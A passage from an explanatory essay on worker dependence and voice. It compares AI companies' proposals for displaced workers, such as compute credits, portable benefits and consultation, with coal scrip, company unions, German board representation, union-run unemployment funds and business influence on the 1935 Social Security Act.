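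In each of these places, workers' alternatives limited how much the provider could take from them. Coal miners could go to other mines nearby, and plantation workers could turn to coffee. At Pullman, the depression removed most of the alternatives just as the company cut wages.

### Staying in a job for the health insurance

Most American workers no longer rent homes from their employer, but many depend on it for health insurance. Staying in a job only to keep that insurance is called job lock.

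Maese's *One in Four U.S. Employees Locked in Jobs for Health Insurance* reports a Gallup survey from late 2025 that included 2,322 workers with insurance from their employer. Twenty-four percent, equivalent to about 23 million people, said they were staying in a job they wanted to leave because they feared losing their coverage, up from 16 percent in 2021. The share was 41 percent among those with three or more chronic conditions, 44 percent among those with medical debt in the household, 30 percent among women, and 20 percent among men.

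People who say they are staying for the insurance might also have stayed for other reasons, so economists study whether workers actually change jobs. In *The Evolution of Job Lock in the U.S.*, Bailey, Colman and Dave (2022) used national surveys from 2001 to 2019 to test whether employer insurance reduced job changes more for people who had no other source of coverage. They estimated that it made workers who could not get insurance through a partner's job about 28 percent less likely to change jobs. For workers with health conditions that insurers used to reject, the estimates ranged from 32 to 45 percent.

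The Affordable Care Act of 2010 should have reduced job lock, because it barred insurers from rejecting sick people and subsidized individual policies. Bailey and colleagues found no sign that it did, and in one survey job lock increased. The individual policies may have been too expensive or too limited to compete with employer plans. The law's requirement that people have insurance may also have made employer plans more valuable.

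The act made job lock worse by requiring family plans to cover children up to age 26. Some plans keep children until the end of the year they turn 26, so a child born in January 1986 could stay on such a plan for up to a year longer than one born a month earlier. *Dependent Insurance Coverage and Parental Job Lock* (Bae, Meckel and Shi, 2025) compared the parents of children born on either side of the new year, using insurance records for 393,791 families. A further year of coverage made parents about 7.7 percent more likely to stay with their employer. Applied nationally, the results imply that the rule kept about 580,000 parents in their jobs.

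The same rule may have lowered parents' wages. Economist Writing Every Day's *Parental Job Lock* cites a 2022 study by Seonghoon Kim and Kanghyock Koh that found a reduction of about $2,600 a year, without a significant drop in employment. It is hard to tell how much of this came from employers passing on the cost of insurance and how much from employers taking advantage of parents who could not easily leave. Coal companies with better sanitation also paid less, even though miners could move.

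*The Long-Term Decline of the U.S. Job Ladder* (Baksy, Caratelli and Engbom, 2026) estimates that an American worker is about half as likely as in the 1980s to receive a better-paying offer from another employer. This decline strengthens the case for the portable benefits that OpenAI proposed, which would reduce dependence on an employer more than any other idea AI companies have published.

### Paying people in computing credits

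AI companies could also create a new kind of dependence if they paid displaced people in their own products. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes Altman as favoring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else" over fixed cash payments. Compute is the computing power that AI models run on. On the *All-In* podcast in 2024, Altman had suggested giving everyone a share of a future model's computing capacity to use, resell or donate. OpenAI's proposed "right to AI" and its credits for researchers would also provide a product rather than cash. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed replacing unemployment payments with credits, so the comparison with scrip applies to a scheme they might design.

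| | Coal scrip | Credits from an AI company | Cash benefit set by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets its value | The coal company, through store prices | The AI company, through the price of its models | The legislature sets the amount, and many sellers compete for it |
| Where people can spend it | The company store, or elsewhere at a discount | That company's services | Anywhere |
| Who can change the terms | The coal company, within the scrip laws | The AI company, unless a contract or law prevents it | The legislature |

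The value of a credit depends on its unit. If the credit is in dollars, the AI company can reduce what it buys by raising prices. If the credit is in tokens, raising prices does not reduce what it buys, but its resale value falls whenever tokens become cheaper. Although this does not hurt someone who wants to use the model, a person who hoped to sell the credit to pay the rent may lose almost all of its value.

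Credits would also be hard to spend on anything else. In 1908 some West Virginia saloons, storekeepers and individuals bought scrip from miners at 65 to 85 percent of its face value. Most coal companies banned this trade, and software companies usually forbid customers to sell promotional credits. Unlike displaced workers given credits, miners could get the same wages in cash if they waited until payday instead of drawing scrip.

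The AI company could let credits expire, restrict them to an older model or suspend an account for breaking its rules. A freelancer whose account was suspended could appeal only to that company, much as a miner could appeal only to the company that owned his house. Weeks describes this as the difference between being a citizen and a customer. A government can cut a cash benefit too, as Alaska's governor did, but voters can remove the governor.

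One reply is that credits would come on top of cash, and that people could sell or refuse them. Scrip was an advance that replaced part of a miner's pay, whereas a free credit would not reduce a clerk's unemployment benefit. For a freelancer who already spends $20 a month on AI, a $20 credit is worth as much as $20 in cash. Credits might also help people learn a skill or start a business. As long as several companies sell similar models, a user who dislikes one company's terms can switch to another, as miners could move to another mine.

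This reply is strong as long as people still receive the cash. If legislators counted credits as income and reduced unemployment benefits to match, refusing the credits would leave people with less support. Freelancers could also find it harder to switch providers once they had built tools and files around one company's model. Both problems are smaller if the credits are in dollars and people can spend them with any provider, which makes them more like vouchers than scrip.

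An AI company could settle most of the argument by letting people choose between $100 of credits and $100 in cash. The number who took the cash would show how much the credits were worth to them. But the company would have a reason not to offer the choice, because credits cost it less than their face value.

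## Worker voice in schemes that companies design

People who cannot afford to leave a provider may still be able to change its rules. Voice is the influence people in a scheme have over how it works. It has four levels: being informed, being consulted, deciding jointly and having an independent power to refuse.

Suppose an insurer plans to replace its claims clerks with software. If managers only announce the date and the severance terms, they are informing the clerks. If they ask for the clerks' views but decide alone, they are consulting them. Under joint decision, managers cannot go ahead until a committee that includes elected clerks agrees. Clerks with an independent power to refuse can stop work through an organization that the insurer did not create and cannot dissolve, usually a union.

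| Grade | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | General Electric's booklet, where workers could look up their expected pension | Workers could not change the amount |
| Being consulted | General Electric's talks with employee representatives during the slump | Managers had the final say |
| Joint decision | The West Coast dock fund, which employer and union trustees ran together | The trustees had to follow the 1960 agreement |
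| Independent power to refuse | The coal miners' strike of 1946 | Miners who had already lost their jobs could not strike |

The Pullman company did not reach even the lowest grade in June 1894, when it refused to receive its workers' committees.

### The Rockefeller plan

An employee representation plan, or company union, is a body of elected worker representatives that the employer sets up and can dissolve. The best-known one followed the Ludlow Massacre of April 1914, when an attack on a strikers' tent camp during a Colorado coal strike killed seventeen people, including women and children. The Rockefeller family controlled the strikers' main employer, the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company. Protesters gathered outside the family's home, and a federal commission questioned John D. Rockefeller Jr., a director of the company. He hired Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labor minister, to help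 design the plan, and Ivy Lee, a founder of modern public relations, to publicize it.

After the United Mine Workers lost the strike, the miners approved the plan in a secret ballot with 84 percent of the 2,846 votes, according to Patmore's *Worker Voice* (2016). In 1916 the company extended the plan to its steelworks at Pueblo, where workers accepted it by 2,321 votes to 863. One of the plan's leading activists there later recalled that conditions were so bad that "any alternative was worth a trial".

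Steelworkers elected one representative for every 150 employees. The representatives met managers at regular conferences and sat on four joint committees, which dealt with disputes, safety, health and housing, and recreation. Each committee had six members from each side. A worker with a grievance could take it to a supervisor, then to higher managers. The company paid all the costs, including representatives' lost wages, and promised not to discriminate against union members.

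Workers gained a good deal from the plan. After years of requests from representatives, the company cut the steelworks' shifts from twelve hours to eight in November 1918. It also built washhouses with toilets and installed drinking fountains. *The Company Union Movement, 1900-1937* (Nelson, 1982) reports that foremen lost their power to discipline and dismiss people at will, and that many of them resigned or lost their jobs over the change. *The Employee Representation Plan*, an online history, cites the meeting transcripts as a sign that managers took the plan seriously.

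In 1920 steelworkers and quarry workers raised 118 issues. The company reported outcomes in the workers' favor in 83 percent of those about working conditions and 67 percent of those about wages, though only about nine issues concerned wages. A 1924 internal report found that managers had counted cases as favorable even when the workers had made considerable concessions. The Pennsylvania Railroad's committees handled 45,930 cases between 1921 and 1924 and settled 48 percent wholly or partly in the employees' favor.

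Representatives could discuss general pay, but they could not stop a cut. In the recession after the First World War, the company asked for a 20 percent reduction at Pueblo and settled for 15 after the representatives objected. It cut pay by another 15 percent in August 1921. The representatives at first rejected a further 10 percent cut in January 1922, but gave in when managers began issuing dismissal notices. The three cuts together reduced pay by about 35 percent. During the last dispute the company also raised the service requirement for election candidates from three months to a year and required them to be American citizens.

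Managers and workers could not decide promotions jointly, even when they agreed. In March 1924 a joint committee voted unanimously to rank one furnace worker above two others because he had served longer. The company's president overruled it on the ground that directing the workforce was a matter for "managing officers". The committee therefore had only a consultative role.

Workers got more through the plan when a union threatened the company. In September 1919 the steelworkers joined a national strike for union recognition, and only 300 of the 6,500 employees reported for work on the first day. The strike failed, but Mary Van Kleeck, a social researcher who studied the plan, thought it had "put more power into the hands of the workers". A few weeks after the strike ended, the company let a joint committee tour eastern steel plants to compare wages, and then granted increases. In 1936, with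 another union drive approaching, the company gave up its right to block arbitration of deadlocked disputes, which moved the plan from consultation toward joint decision.

Outside unions also affected pay more directly. The company tied its miners' wages to rates that the United Mine Workers had negotiated at rival coal companies, so the miners benefited from the power of an independent union. Its steelworkers had no such benefit because the company tied their wages to those at U.S. Steel, which had no union.

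### How company unions spread

Patmore reports that 145 companies had representation plans in 1919, covering about 404,000 workers. By 1928, 399 companies had plans covering 1.5 million workers, equal to 45 percent of trade union membership. The Depression reduced coverage to 1.26 million by 1932. Coverage then at least doubled in three years, and estimates for the mid-1930s range from 2.5 million workers to about 3 million, more than the unions had.

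This last increase was a reaction to the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933, which recognized workers' right to bargain through representatives of their choice. Employers hurried to set up their own representation plans. U.S. Steel, which had rejected such plans in the 1920s, introduced them in all its mills and mines that month without involving workers in the design.

Nelson thinks it is a mistake to treat all company unions alike. Employers started some under pressure from government or unions, and others because representation was fashionable after the war. Of those started under pressure, at least 80 percent lasted three years or less. The durable ones covered perhaps half a million workers at several hundred firms, most of which already took personnel management seriously. Smith and Tennent (2024), in *The Employee Representation Plan Movement in the United States, 1913–1935*,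 see the whole movement as an attempt to legitimize big business to the public and its own workers.

### Why Congress banned them in 1935

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 (the Wagner Act) made it illegal for an employer to "dominate or interfere with the formation or administration of any labor organization", or to support one financially. Congress defined a labor organization broadly enough to include any employee committee that dealt with an employer about grievances, pay, hours or conditions of work.

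William Leiserson, an industrial relations scholar who had praised many company unions in the 1920s, argued that a company could not fairly sit on both sides of a bargain. He told Congress that workers needed a commercial contract for their labor, and that a company running its workers' organization was helping to sell the labor it was buying.

The bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Wagner of New York, also had an economic reason. He believed that the Depression persisted because workers had too little to spend, and that strong unions would raise wages across whole industries. A company union could not do that, because it covered only one employer while competitors went on cutting pay. Wagner conceded that company unions had improved personal relations and welfare programs. But some employers were using theirs as an excuse to refuse elections or ignore the results, which turned opinion against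 all company unions.

The courts applied the ban strictly. In 1939 the Supreme Court ruled against a plan at Newport News Shipbuilding, even though the company no longer paid the representatives' expenses and workers had preferred the plan to outside unions in a secret ballot.

The ban still restricts what a nonunion company can set up. *The Case for the Company Union* (Kaufman, 2000) gives the examples of Polaroid and the Donnelly Company, which appeared in a 1984 book on the hundred best American employers partly because of their employee committees. Both companies had to disband the committees after the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, challenged their legality. Delta Air Lines can run employee councils because airlines and railroads come under an older law, which permits such bodies as long as they do not bargain collectively or interfere with workers' choice of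 a union.

An American insurer without a union can legally tell its clerks about new software and collect their suggestions. If it sets up a committee where elected clerks and managers decide together whose jobs will change, it will probably break the law. The law allows joint decisions, but in practice workers need an independent union to get them, and only about one American worker in ten belongs to one.

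### Was the ban a mistake?

Kaufman, a labor economist, argues that companies' employee representation plans gave workers a real voice. He accepts that many plans were shams, particularly those that companies set up in a hurry in 1933, but says the fair test is how the leading plans worked in the 1920s, when companies adopted them freely. Employers such as Standard Oil of New Jersey kept and improved their plans after 1921, although the threat from unions had faded. At Leeds & Northrup, which made scientific instruments, employee delegates asked for a pension scheme in 1926, and one was in operation the next year.

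He relies heavily on Leiserson's pre-Depression writings, because Leiserson sympathized with unions and had no motive to flatter employers. Leiserson judged that unskilled and semi-skilled workers had gained more from representation plans over the previous six years than from organized labor. The American Federation of Labor, the main union federation, mostly organized skilled craftsmen and showed little interest in immigrants, women or factory hands, which left many of these workers with no representation other than a company union.

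The opposing case is that employers used the plans to keep unions out. A 1922 study by Earl Miller, which Patmore describes, concluded that this was a purpose of most plans, though not the only one. After Walworth Manufacturing in Boston introduced a works council, union membership there fell from 80 percent of workers to 20 percent. At Virginia Bridge and Iron, it fell from 90 percent to 2 percent. The Colorado company promised not to punish union members while employing spies to identify union activists.

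These figures do not show whether the workers were worse off, since some may have left the union because the council served them better. The evidence on efficiency is also unclear. Kaufman cites Ernest Burton's 1926 study as finding that the plans raised output and morale, but Patmore cites the same study as finding that they did not necessarily do so.

Workers' votes are the most direct evidence of their support for company unions. In elections that federal boards held between 1933 and 1935, one worker in three chose to keep the company union. From 1935 to 1941, company plans and the independent local unions that grew out of them won about half of their contests with the national unions. Kaufman thinks the one-in-three figure understates support for company unions, because the boards usually stepped in only where there was a serious dispute.

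Patmore doubts that the votes measured opinion accurately, because employers dismissed union activists, hired spies and campaigned for their own plans. Before a vote at Bethlehem Steel, the company plan held a concert by Duke Ellington's orchestra on the same night as a union dance. At Pueblo in 1938 the company's plan won by 2,426 votes to 198, but many workers believed they would lose their insurance and pensions if they voted against it. Workers there rejected the national union by 2,670 to 1,783 in 1941, then chose it with 58 percent of the vote in 1942, after wartime production had brought in many new workers.

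The 1941 result is hard to explain by fear alone, because by then the labor board had already ordered the company to stop recognizing the plan. A substantial number of workers probably did prefer a company body. But workers could prefer the plan in ordinary years even though it failed in 1922, when they most needed to refuse something. Kaufman's evidence is strongest on grievances, safety and benefits, and weakest on pay cuts and layoffs, which are what a displaced worker mainly needs help with.

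### Workers on German company boards

German law gives workers a formal role that employers don't design. In companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives. In larger companies they elect half, but shareholders have the tie-breaking vote. Workers in any workplace with at least five employees can also elect a works council, which has a right to decide jointly with the employer on matters such as working hours, leave and employee monitoring. Works councils cover about 40 percent of German workers.

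The effect of worker board seats is hard to measure because companies that have them differ in size and age from those that do not. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining 2019) gets around this by using a 1994 change in the law. Until then, stock corporations of any size had to give workers a third of the seats. The reform dropped the requirement for companies incorporated after August 10, 1994, unless they reached 500 employees, but kept it for older ones. Two otherwise similar companies could therefore have different boards because one had incorporated a few months earlier.

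The three economists used social security records to compare pay at stock corporations founded shortly before and after the cutoff. They also made the same comparison among limited liability companies of the same ages, whose rules had not changed. If the older limited liability companies also paid more, age, not the board, would explain the gap.

Jäger and colleagues found that worker directors had no effect on wages, on inequality within firms or on the share of revenue that went to workers. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a wage gain of more than about 4 percent, whereas American unions are usually associated with pay 10 to 20 percent higher. Investment rose, if anything, although the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted in 1979 that worker directors would discourage it. A summary of the paper put long-term capital at 40 to 50 percent higher. Jäger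 and Schoefer (2026) are more cautious in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, describing capital intensity as only slightly higher.

The 2019 version of the paper also reported that worker representation reduced outsourcing and moderately shifted employment toward skilled workers. Outsourcing is the closest of these outcomes to replacement by AI, since both move work away from the company's own staff. If the result is right, worker directors may protect some jobs even though they do not raise pay. But the economists left it out of a later abstract and the 2026 review, so it is weak evidence. The shift toward skilled labor would do little for a clerk whose routine work was cut first.

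Jäger and Schoefer offer several reasons why the effects are so small. Shareholders can outvote the workers, many European firms already consult staff informally, and industry-wide bargaining already settles much of what a board might argue about. Finland has a looser system, in which each firm negotiates the form of representation with its workers, and the result is mostly information sharing. The system, introduced in 1991 for firms with at least 150 employees, raised wages slightly and productivity by more. So informing or consulting workers can have value without transferring power to them, at least where they have other protections.

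Board seats for workers would help the people AI displaces only if they worked for the company whose board it was. A German-style law would give an AI developer's engineers a say in what it builds. An insurer's claims clerks would have representatives on the insurer's board, who could argue about how fast to adopt the software, but none on the developer's board.

### What AI companies have offered

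OpenAI wants workers to have formal input into how their employers use AI, but this is only consultation, because the employer can listen and then do as it planned. An American employer without a union would also violate the 1935 ban if it created an elected committee and discussed working conditions with it. Most workplaces would therefore need either a union or a change in the law to adopt the proposal. A union would give workers more than OpenAI has suggested. A change in the law could bring back bodies like the Pueblo committees, which might suit many workers until the employer wanted to cut jobs.

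OpenAI also asked the public to comment on its plan by e-mail. This was a weak form of consultation because the respondents were self-selected and represented nobody else. When the company closed the inbox in June, it did not explain in its announcement how the 400 or more responses would change the plan. But it presented its ideas as a starting point for others to settle "through the democratic process", which would give voters the final decision.

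Agreements between AI companies and unions have gone somewhat further. In December 2023 Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, announced a partnership to share information about AI and bring workers' views into its development. Microsoft also agreed to a framework for staying neutral when its employees consider joining a union. Neutrality may matter more than consultation because it helps workers gain an independent power to refuse. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a training academy for teachers, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Teachers may learn a great deal there, but the training does not give them a vote on whether their schools adopt AI.

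None of these arrangements gives people who have already lost their jobs a say in the support they receive.

### Unions that pay unemployment benefits

One proposal from outside the industry, *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026), would let unions and worker centers, which are nonprofits that assist workers without a union, run unemployment insurance funds. Workers could stay with their state's fund or choose a certified union-run one. Payroll contributions would go to the fund each worker chose, with federal subsidies added. The union-run funds would pay benefits, help unemployed workers look for jobs and connect them with training. Hertel-Fernandez wants to rebuild the labor movement as well as the safety net, partly by bringing workers into contact with a union when they most need help.

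*Solidarity Insurance*, an outline of the same idea from PERI, a research institute at the University of Massachusetts, adds a layer of benefits for AI displacement, funded by taxes on AI platforms. It would replace 60 percent of previous wages for at least six months and cover strikers and people entering the labor market. Graduates who cannot find a first job would qualify at once, whereas under Anthropic's plan they would wait until unemployment reached about 10 percent. PERI estimates that similar reforms might raise employers' average payroll cost from about 0.6 percent of wages to about 2 percent in good times. On a salary of $50,000, that is a rise from $300 to $1,000 a year.

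In the nineteenth century, European unions paid unemployment benefits out of their members' contributions. In 1901 the Belgian city of Ghent began to subsidize these funds, and about ten countries adopted what became known as the Ghent system. Most of them replaced it with compulsory state insurance around the Second World War, because voluntary funds could not spread the risk over the whole workforce. Versions survive in Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Belgium, some of which still had union membership as high as 80 percent in the mid-1990s. When Swedish governments deliberately weakened the system, union membership dropped substantially.

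The left-wing think tank People's Policy Project opposes copying the Ghent system. Its *Is the Ghent Unemployment System a Good Idea* (2023) argues that union-run unemployment funds have the usual defects of voluntary insurance, and that they work only because the state sets most of the rules and pays a basic allowance to unemployed people who do not qualify for the union-run benefits.

Hertel-Fernandez's version avoids the worst of this problem. Anyone who did not choose a union fund would stay in the state fund, and the state would transfer enough money to the union funds to cover benefits for the people who chose them. Polling for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, found that at least half of voters supported it after hearing arguments on both sides. But the full version would need legislation, and unions might struggle to serve people in occupations they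 have never organized.

On the scale of voice, the funds would come closest to joint decision, with unions running the service and legislators setting the minimum benefit. They would not give a clerk any direct power over an AI developer, but they would change unions' incentives. The coal miners' fund lost no income when it dropped its long-term unemployed in 1960, because coal companies paid it by the ton rather than by the number of people it covered. A union that was paid for each jobless person it served, and could lose that person to the state fund, would have a financial reason to look after people who had stopped working.

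## How business shaped public social insurance

Union-run unemployment funds would need an act of Congress, and so would most of what OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed. A company cannot cancel a public program the way it can cancel its own pension plan, but it can help write the program, bargain over the details or try to keep it from passing. American employers did all three between 1931 and 1935, and scholars still disagree about how much difference they made.

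### The Swope Plan

The closest precedent for the AI companies' plans came from General Electric. In September 1931 its president, Gerard Swope, used a dinner of electrical manufacturers in New York to propose a reorganization of American industry. He had sketched it, Wise writes, on scrap paper and the backs of envelopes during a sea voyage. Companies would get permission to coordinate prices and production, which the antitrust laws restricted, and they would have to insure their workers. Time's *Industry* gives the main terms:

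- Companies with at least 50 employees that did business across state lines could form trade associations to standardize accounting and products and to stabilize prices.
- They could adopt the plan at once and would have to do so within three years, unless a federal supervisor gave them longer.
- Each company would provide accident compensation, life and disability insurance, a pension from age 70 and unemployment insurance.
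- Worker and company would split the insurance premiums, and the company would match a worker's pension savings up to $50 a year.
- Exporters would get a tax deduction to offset the cost, because some foreign rivals did not provide such benefits.

Workers could take their benefits with them to another company or industry, which was far better than usual in 1931. The pension was modest. With 4 percent interest, a worker who started at 40, saved $50 a year and got the full match would have had about $5,600 at 70, roughly nine times the average annual company pension in 1927. One who started at 60 would have had about $1,200. Farmhands, domestic servants and employees of small firms would have had nothing.

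The trade associations would have run the system, with a federal body as referee. *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) quotes Swope telling Congress in 1931 that "the moment government begins to help there is no economic restraint." The book that Swope and a business journalist produced about the plan openly called for a "modicum of dictatorship" and nominated three company heads, including Swope, for the post.

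The presidents of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Pennsylvania Railroad liked Swope's plan. The chairman of Baldwin Locomotive Works told Time he had no comment because he did not believe in it. President Hoover rejected it as statist and unconstitutional. Swope's business allies also cared more about his cartels than his insurance. According to Hacker and Pierson, the Chamber and the National Association of Manufacturers favored some of the price-fixing ideas but had no interest in the social legislation.

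General Electric's own unemployment fund weakened the case for leaving unemployment insurance to industry. Over three months from December 1930, it paid about 7,600 workers a total of $330,000, or about $43 each. By September 1932 the company's president, Gerard Swope, admitted that the fund was inadequate, though the company never missed a dividend.

Swope had advised Franklin Roosevelt's campaign, and he told General Electric's managers in 1932 that they had little to fear from a family of "coupon clippers". The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 resembled his plan in using trade associations to limit competition and overproduction. But it put government officials in charge, gave workers a right to choose their own representatives, and left out the compulsory pensions and insurance.

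In November Swope tried to regain control for business. Time's *Recovery* describes his second plan, in which each trade association would elect executives to supervise its own industry, with government agents in the minority. Labor leaders doubted that boards of corporate executives would protect workers, according to *Economic Highlights*, a newspaper column of the time. Roosevelt's advisers called the idea "business fascism", and Swope went on national radio to say he had not meant to undercut the government. The Supreme Court struck down the Recovery Act in 1935.

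Swope had proposed coordination and insurance together, but Congress adopted the coordination separately. Congress could also adopt some of OpenAI's twenty ideas without the others. For example, it could pay for a "right to AI", which would bring OpenAI customers, and never create the wealth fund.

### Employers and the Social Security Act

In 1934 Roosevelt set up a cabinet-level Committee on Economic Security to design old-age and unemployment insurance. Its Advisory Council included five employers, among them Swope and Marion Folsom, an executive at Kodak. Folsom recalled that Roosevelt was "lucky to get five" and estimated that only about 5 percent of employers favored anything like what became the Social Security Act.

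Businessmen also sat on the Commerce Department's Business Advisory and Planning Council, which Swope had chaired. One member testified for unemployment insurance, telling senators that the economy had given too little attention to the security of the worker, according to the Social Security Administration's *Economic Security Act*. At a private meeting in October 1934, however, Robert Lund, chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers, said the council's members almost unanimously thought they should oppose unemployment insurance but were inclined to "support something which they themselves don't believe in."

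Some of the experts who worked on the act also had ties to business. John D. Rockefeller Jr. funded Industrial Relations Counselors, a research group that advised large companies. Murray Latimer wrote his pension survey there and helped run benefit plans for several Standard Oil companies before he worked on the act's old-age insurance. He worked with J. Douglas Brown, who headed an industrial relations department at Princeton that the Rockefeller group had created. The libertarian Mises Wire, which is hostile to Social Security, says Brown and the big-business members of the Advisory Council insisted that no employer should escape the pension tax.

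Hacker and Pierson looked for specific features of the act that employers had asked for. They found three visible attempts, all of which failed.

| What employers wanted | Who pushed for it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A federal tax for unemployment insurance, paid out to the states as subsidies, which might have allowed more federal control | The head of Industrial Relations Counselors, all five employers and a majority of the Advisory Council | The cabinet committee rejected it, partly on constitutional grounds |
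| Contributions from workers as well as employers to unemployment insurance | All five employers | The cabinet committee rejected it |
| An exemption for companies with their own pension plans (the Clark Amendment) | An insurance broker, with more than 100 companies reportedly in support | The Senate passed it, and the House refused |

Southern employers did better without a seat on the Advisory Council, because Southern Democrats held senior positions in Congress and protected a low-wage farm economy that depended on Black labor. Congress left farm and domestic workers out of the Social Security Act's social insurance, which excluded three-fifths of Black workers. It also removed any national minimum for the separate payments to the elderly poor. These changes affected who was covered more than anything the Advisory Council did.

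### The Clark Amendment

Senator Bennett Champ Clark of Missouri proposed to let a company stay out of federal old-age insurance if it ran an approved pension plan of its own. The idea came from insurance lobbyists led by Walter Forster, whose firm sold such plans. It is the clearest case in the record of a company trying to replace public insurance with its own, and the terms were stricter than critics sometimes allow. As Clark explained them in the Congressional Record (1935):

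- The plan had to be open to employees of any age, and no employee had to join.
- Its benefits had to be at least as good as the government's.
- The contributions had to total at least as much as the federal tax and go to an insurer or an approved trustee, out of the company's reach.
- For a worker who left the plan, the company had to pay the Treasury all the missed taxes with 3 percent interest, so that the worker could join the federal program as if always a member.

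Few company pensions of the time offered so much protection, but senators still found gaps. Robert Wagner of New York pointed out that employees could choose the plan, but employers did not have to accept them. Alben Barkley of Kentucky worried that companies would keep their younger workers and leave the older ones to the government. Clark answered that a company could not gain by this, since it would pay at least the full tax either way.

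That answer addresses the company's motive but not the harm to everyone else. Suppose two employers each have 100 workers. The same pension costs $20 a year for each of the first employer's workers, who are young and whose money has decades to grow, and $60 for each of the second employer's workers, who are older. A tax of $40 per worker covers them all. If the first employer leaves the public program, it still pays $40 per worker, which buys them a pension twice as large. The employer saves nothing, as Clark said, but the public fund now collects $40 each for workers who cost $60. Insurers call this adverse selection, and it is why the Roosevelt administration thought the amendment could destroy the program.

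The Social Security Administration's *The Clark Amendment* adds that workers would again have been tied to the company that held their pension, and that some companies would have set up sham plans to avoid the tax. The agency has an interest in the program, but the drafting history supports its point about sham plans. The Senate adopted the amendment by 51 votes to 35 in June 1935, the House would not accept it, and the two chambers deadlocked for weeks. Three lawyers, one of them chosen by Clark, then spent two weeks trying to write a version that only reputable plans could use, but reported that they could not close the loopholes in that time. The Senate gave way on the understanding that work on the exemption would continue, and Roosevelt signed the act without it in August.

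The Senate Finance Committee's *Private Pension Systems* (1936) records that members of both houses discussed the question again on March 30, 1936, with Forster present. Nothing came of it. Thomas Eliot, one of the three lawyers, later recalled a senator telling him that Forster no longer wanted the amendment. Forster had expected federal insurance to ruin his business, but it had instead "got everybody thinking about pension plans."

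The libertarian magazine Reason (1996) uses these votes to argue that the country nearly kept a basically private pension system. The Senate did come close to changing the program, but only a third of the House voted to strike old-age insurance from the bill, and most workers had no company plan to keep.

### Did business shape the act?

Sociologists and historians have built the case for business influence out of several claims, and the evidence for each is of different quality.

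One claim is that business shaped the Social Security Act by supplying the experts who drafted it. Domhoff, in *How Corporate Moderates Created the Social Security Act*, stresses that Rockefeller employed several of the experts who worked out the details. The sociologist Jill Quadagno argued in 1984 that the largest corporations influenced the act through such experts and through the Advisory Council, while southern planters worked through Congress. Hacker and Pierson reply that the experts had varied careers, that most of the senior officials had no such ties, and that the council first met in November 1934, when most of the drafting was over. They also trace the unemployment scheme to two Wisconsin reformers who had devised it in 1933. Their reply is strong on unemployment insurance but weaker on old-age insurance, where Latimer and Brown did help to write the plan. Even there, working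 for Rockefeller did not necessarily mean sharing the views of other employers, most of whom opposed the result.

Another claim is that the ideas came from business. Edward Berkowitz and Kim McQuaid, historians who emphasize its role, point to employers who had experimented with pensions and unemployment funds. Brents (1984), in *Capitalism, Corporate Liberalism and Social Policy*, argues that business did not control the drafting but had already set the limits of the debate, so reformers put preserving capitalism ahead of workers' needs. The pension design gives the claim of business origins some support, because workers paid a payroll tax and earned a pension related to their wages, much as they might in a commercial plan. But reformers had also studied European social insurance for decades, and no company plan was compulsory for the whole country.

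There is also no proof that business support got the act through Congress. The National Association of Manufacturers opposed it from the start, and the Chamber of Commerce did so from May 1935. In testimony preserved by the Social Security Administration, an editor who had surveyed industries by telegraph told senators that business was still "making up its mind" and asked for "very, very slow action." Edwin Witte, who directed the committee's staff, thought that unemployment insurance could probably pass "whether a single employer is for it or not."

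Skocpol and Edwin Amenta, who answered Quadagno in *Did Capitalists Shape Social Security?*, belong to a school that explains the Social Security Act through political institutions, such as officials, parties, earlier policies and the seniority of southern congressmen. Hacker and Pierson accept much of this but think it leaves out the power that companies have without lobbying. Before 1929, states avoided costly benefits because they feared that employers would move to a cheaper state. By 1929 only six had passed old-age pension laws, and about 1,000 people nationwide drew a pension under them. But states readily adopted accident compensation, which 95 percent of the 25,000 employers surveyed in 1910 favored. Once the Depression had moved the decision to Washington, employers could no longer avoid the cost by changing states, because a federal tax applied in all of them.

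Peter Swenson makes the most interesting argument for business influence because he accepts that popular pressure got the act passed. His *Arranged Alliance* argues that reformers expected to win business over afterwards, since companies with decent benefits would welcome a tax that also fell on "chiselers", the rivals who undercut them by treating workers badly. Brown's insistence that no employer escape the tax fits this argument well. But Hacker and Pierson find little direct evidence that reformers planned it, and they warn against treating later business support as evidence of support in 1935. When Fortune surveyed executives in 1939, 17 percent wanted to repeal Social Security, 24 percent wanted to keep it as it was, and most wanted changes. Some of those who had stopped fighting it still disliked it, while others, like Forster, had realized only later that it served their interests.

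Paster observes in *Bringing Power Back In*, a review of the field, that since the 1990s researchers have paid more attention to what business wanted than to how much power it had. Both help explain the Social Security Act of 1935. A few large employers could live with the act or gain from it, but most could not stop it, and their weakness better explains why it passed. The employers Roosevelt consulted had influence because the others had lost. *Capitalists and Social Security* (1991), a reply by sociologists to critics, adds that protest and economic crisis had divided capitalists over what to do.

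### What AI companies propose and what they lobby for

AI companies today are in a much stronger position than manufacturers were in 1935, so their proposals, if sincere, may reflect what they want more than what they would accept under pressure. One way to judge sincerity is to look at what a company wanted before anyone threatened it. Altman published his idea of a yearly tax payable in shares in March 2021, before ChatGPT existed and five years before Senator Sanders's bill, so his interest in public ownership is probably genuine. But the offer has become much smaller, from a stake that would have grown every year to the single 5 percent stake that OpenAI discussed in 2026.

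A company's behavior when a binding rule is close to passing is better evidence still. The recent fights have mostly been over safety rules.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models (2024) | Opposed it and said that such rules belonged in Washington | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| California's SB 53, a narrower law on safety disclosures (2025) | Asked the state to accept companies that followed federal or European arrangements | Endorsed it |
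| Federal limits on state AI laws (2025) | Asked the White House for relief from state bills | Opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws |

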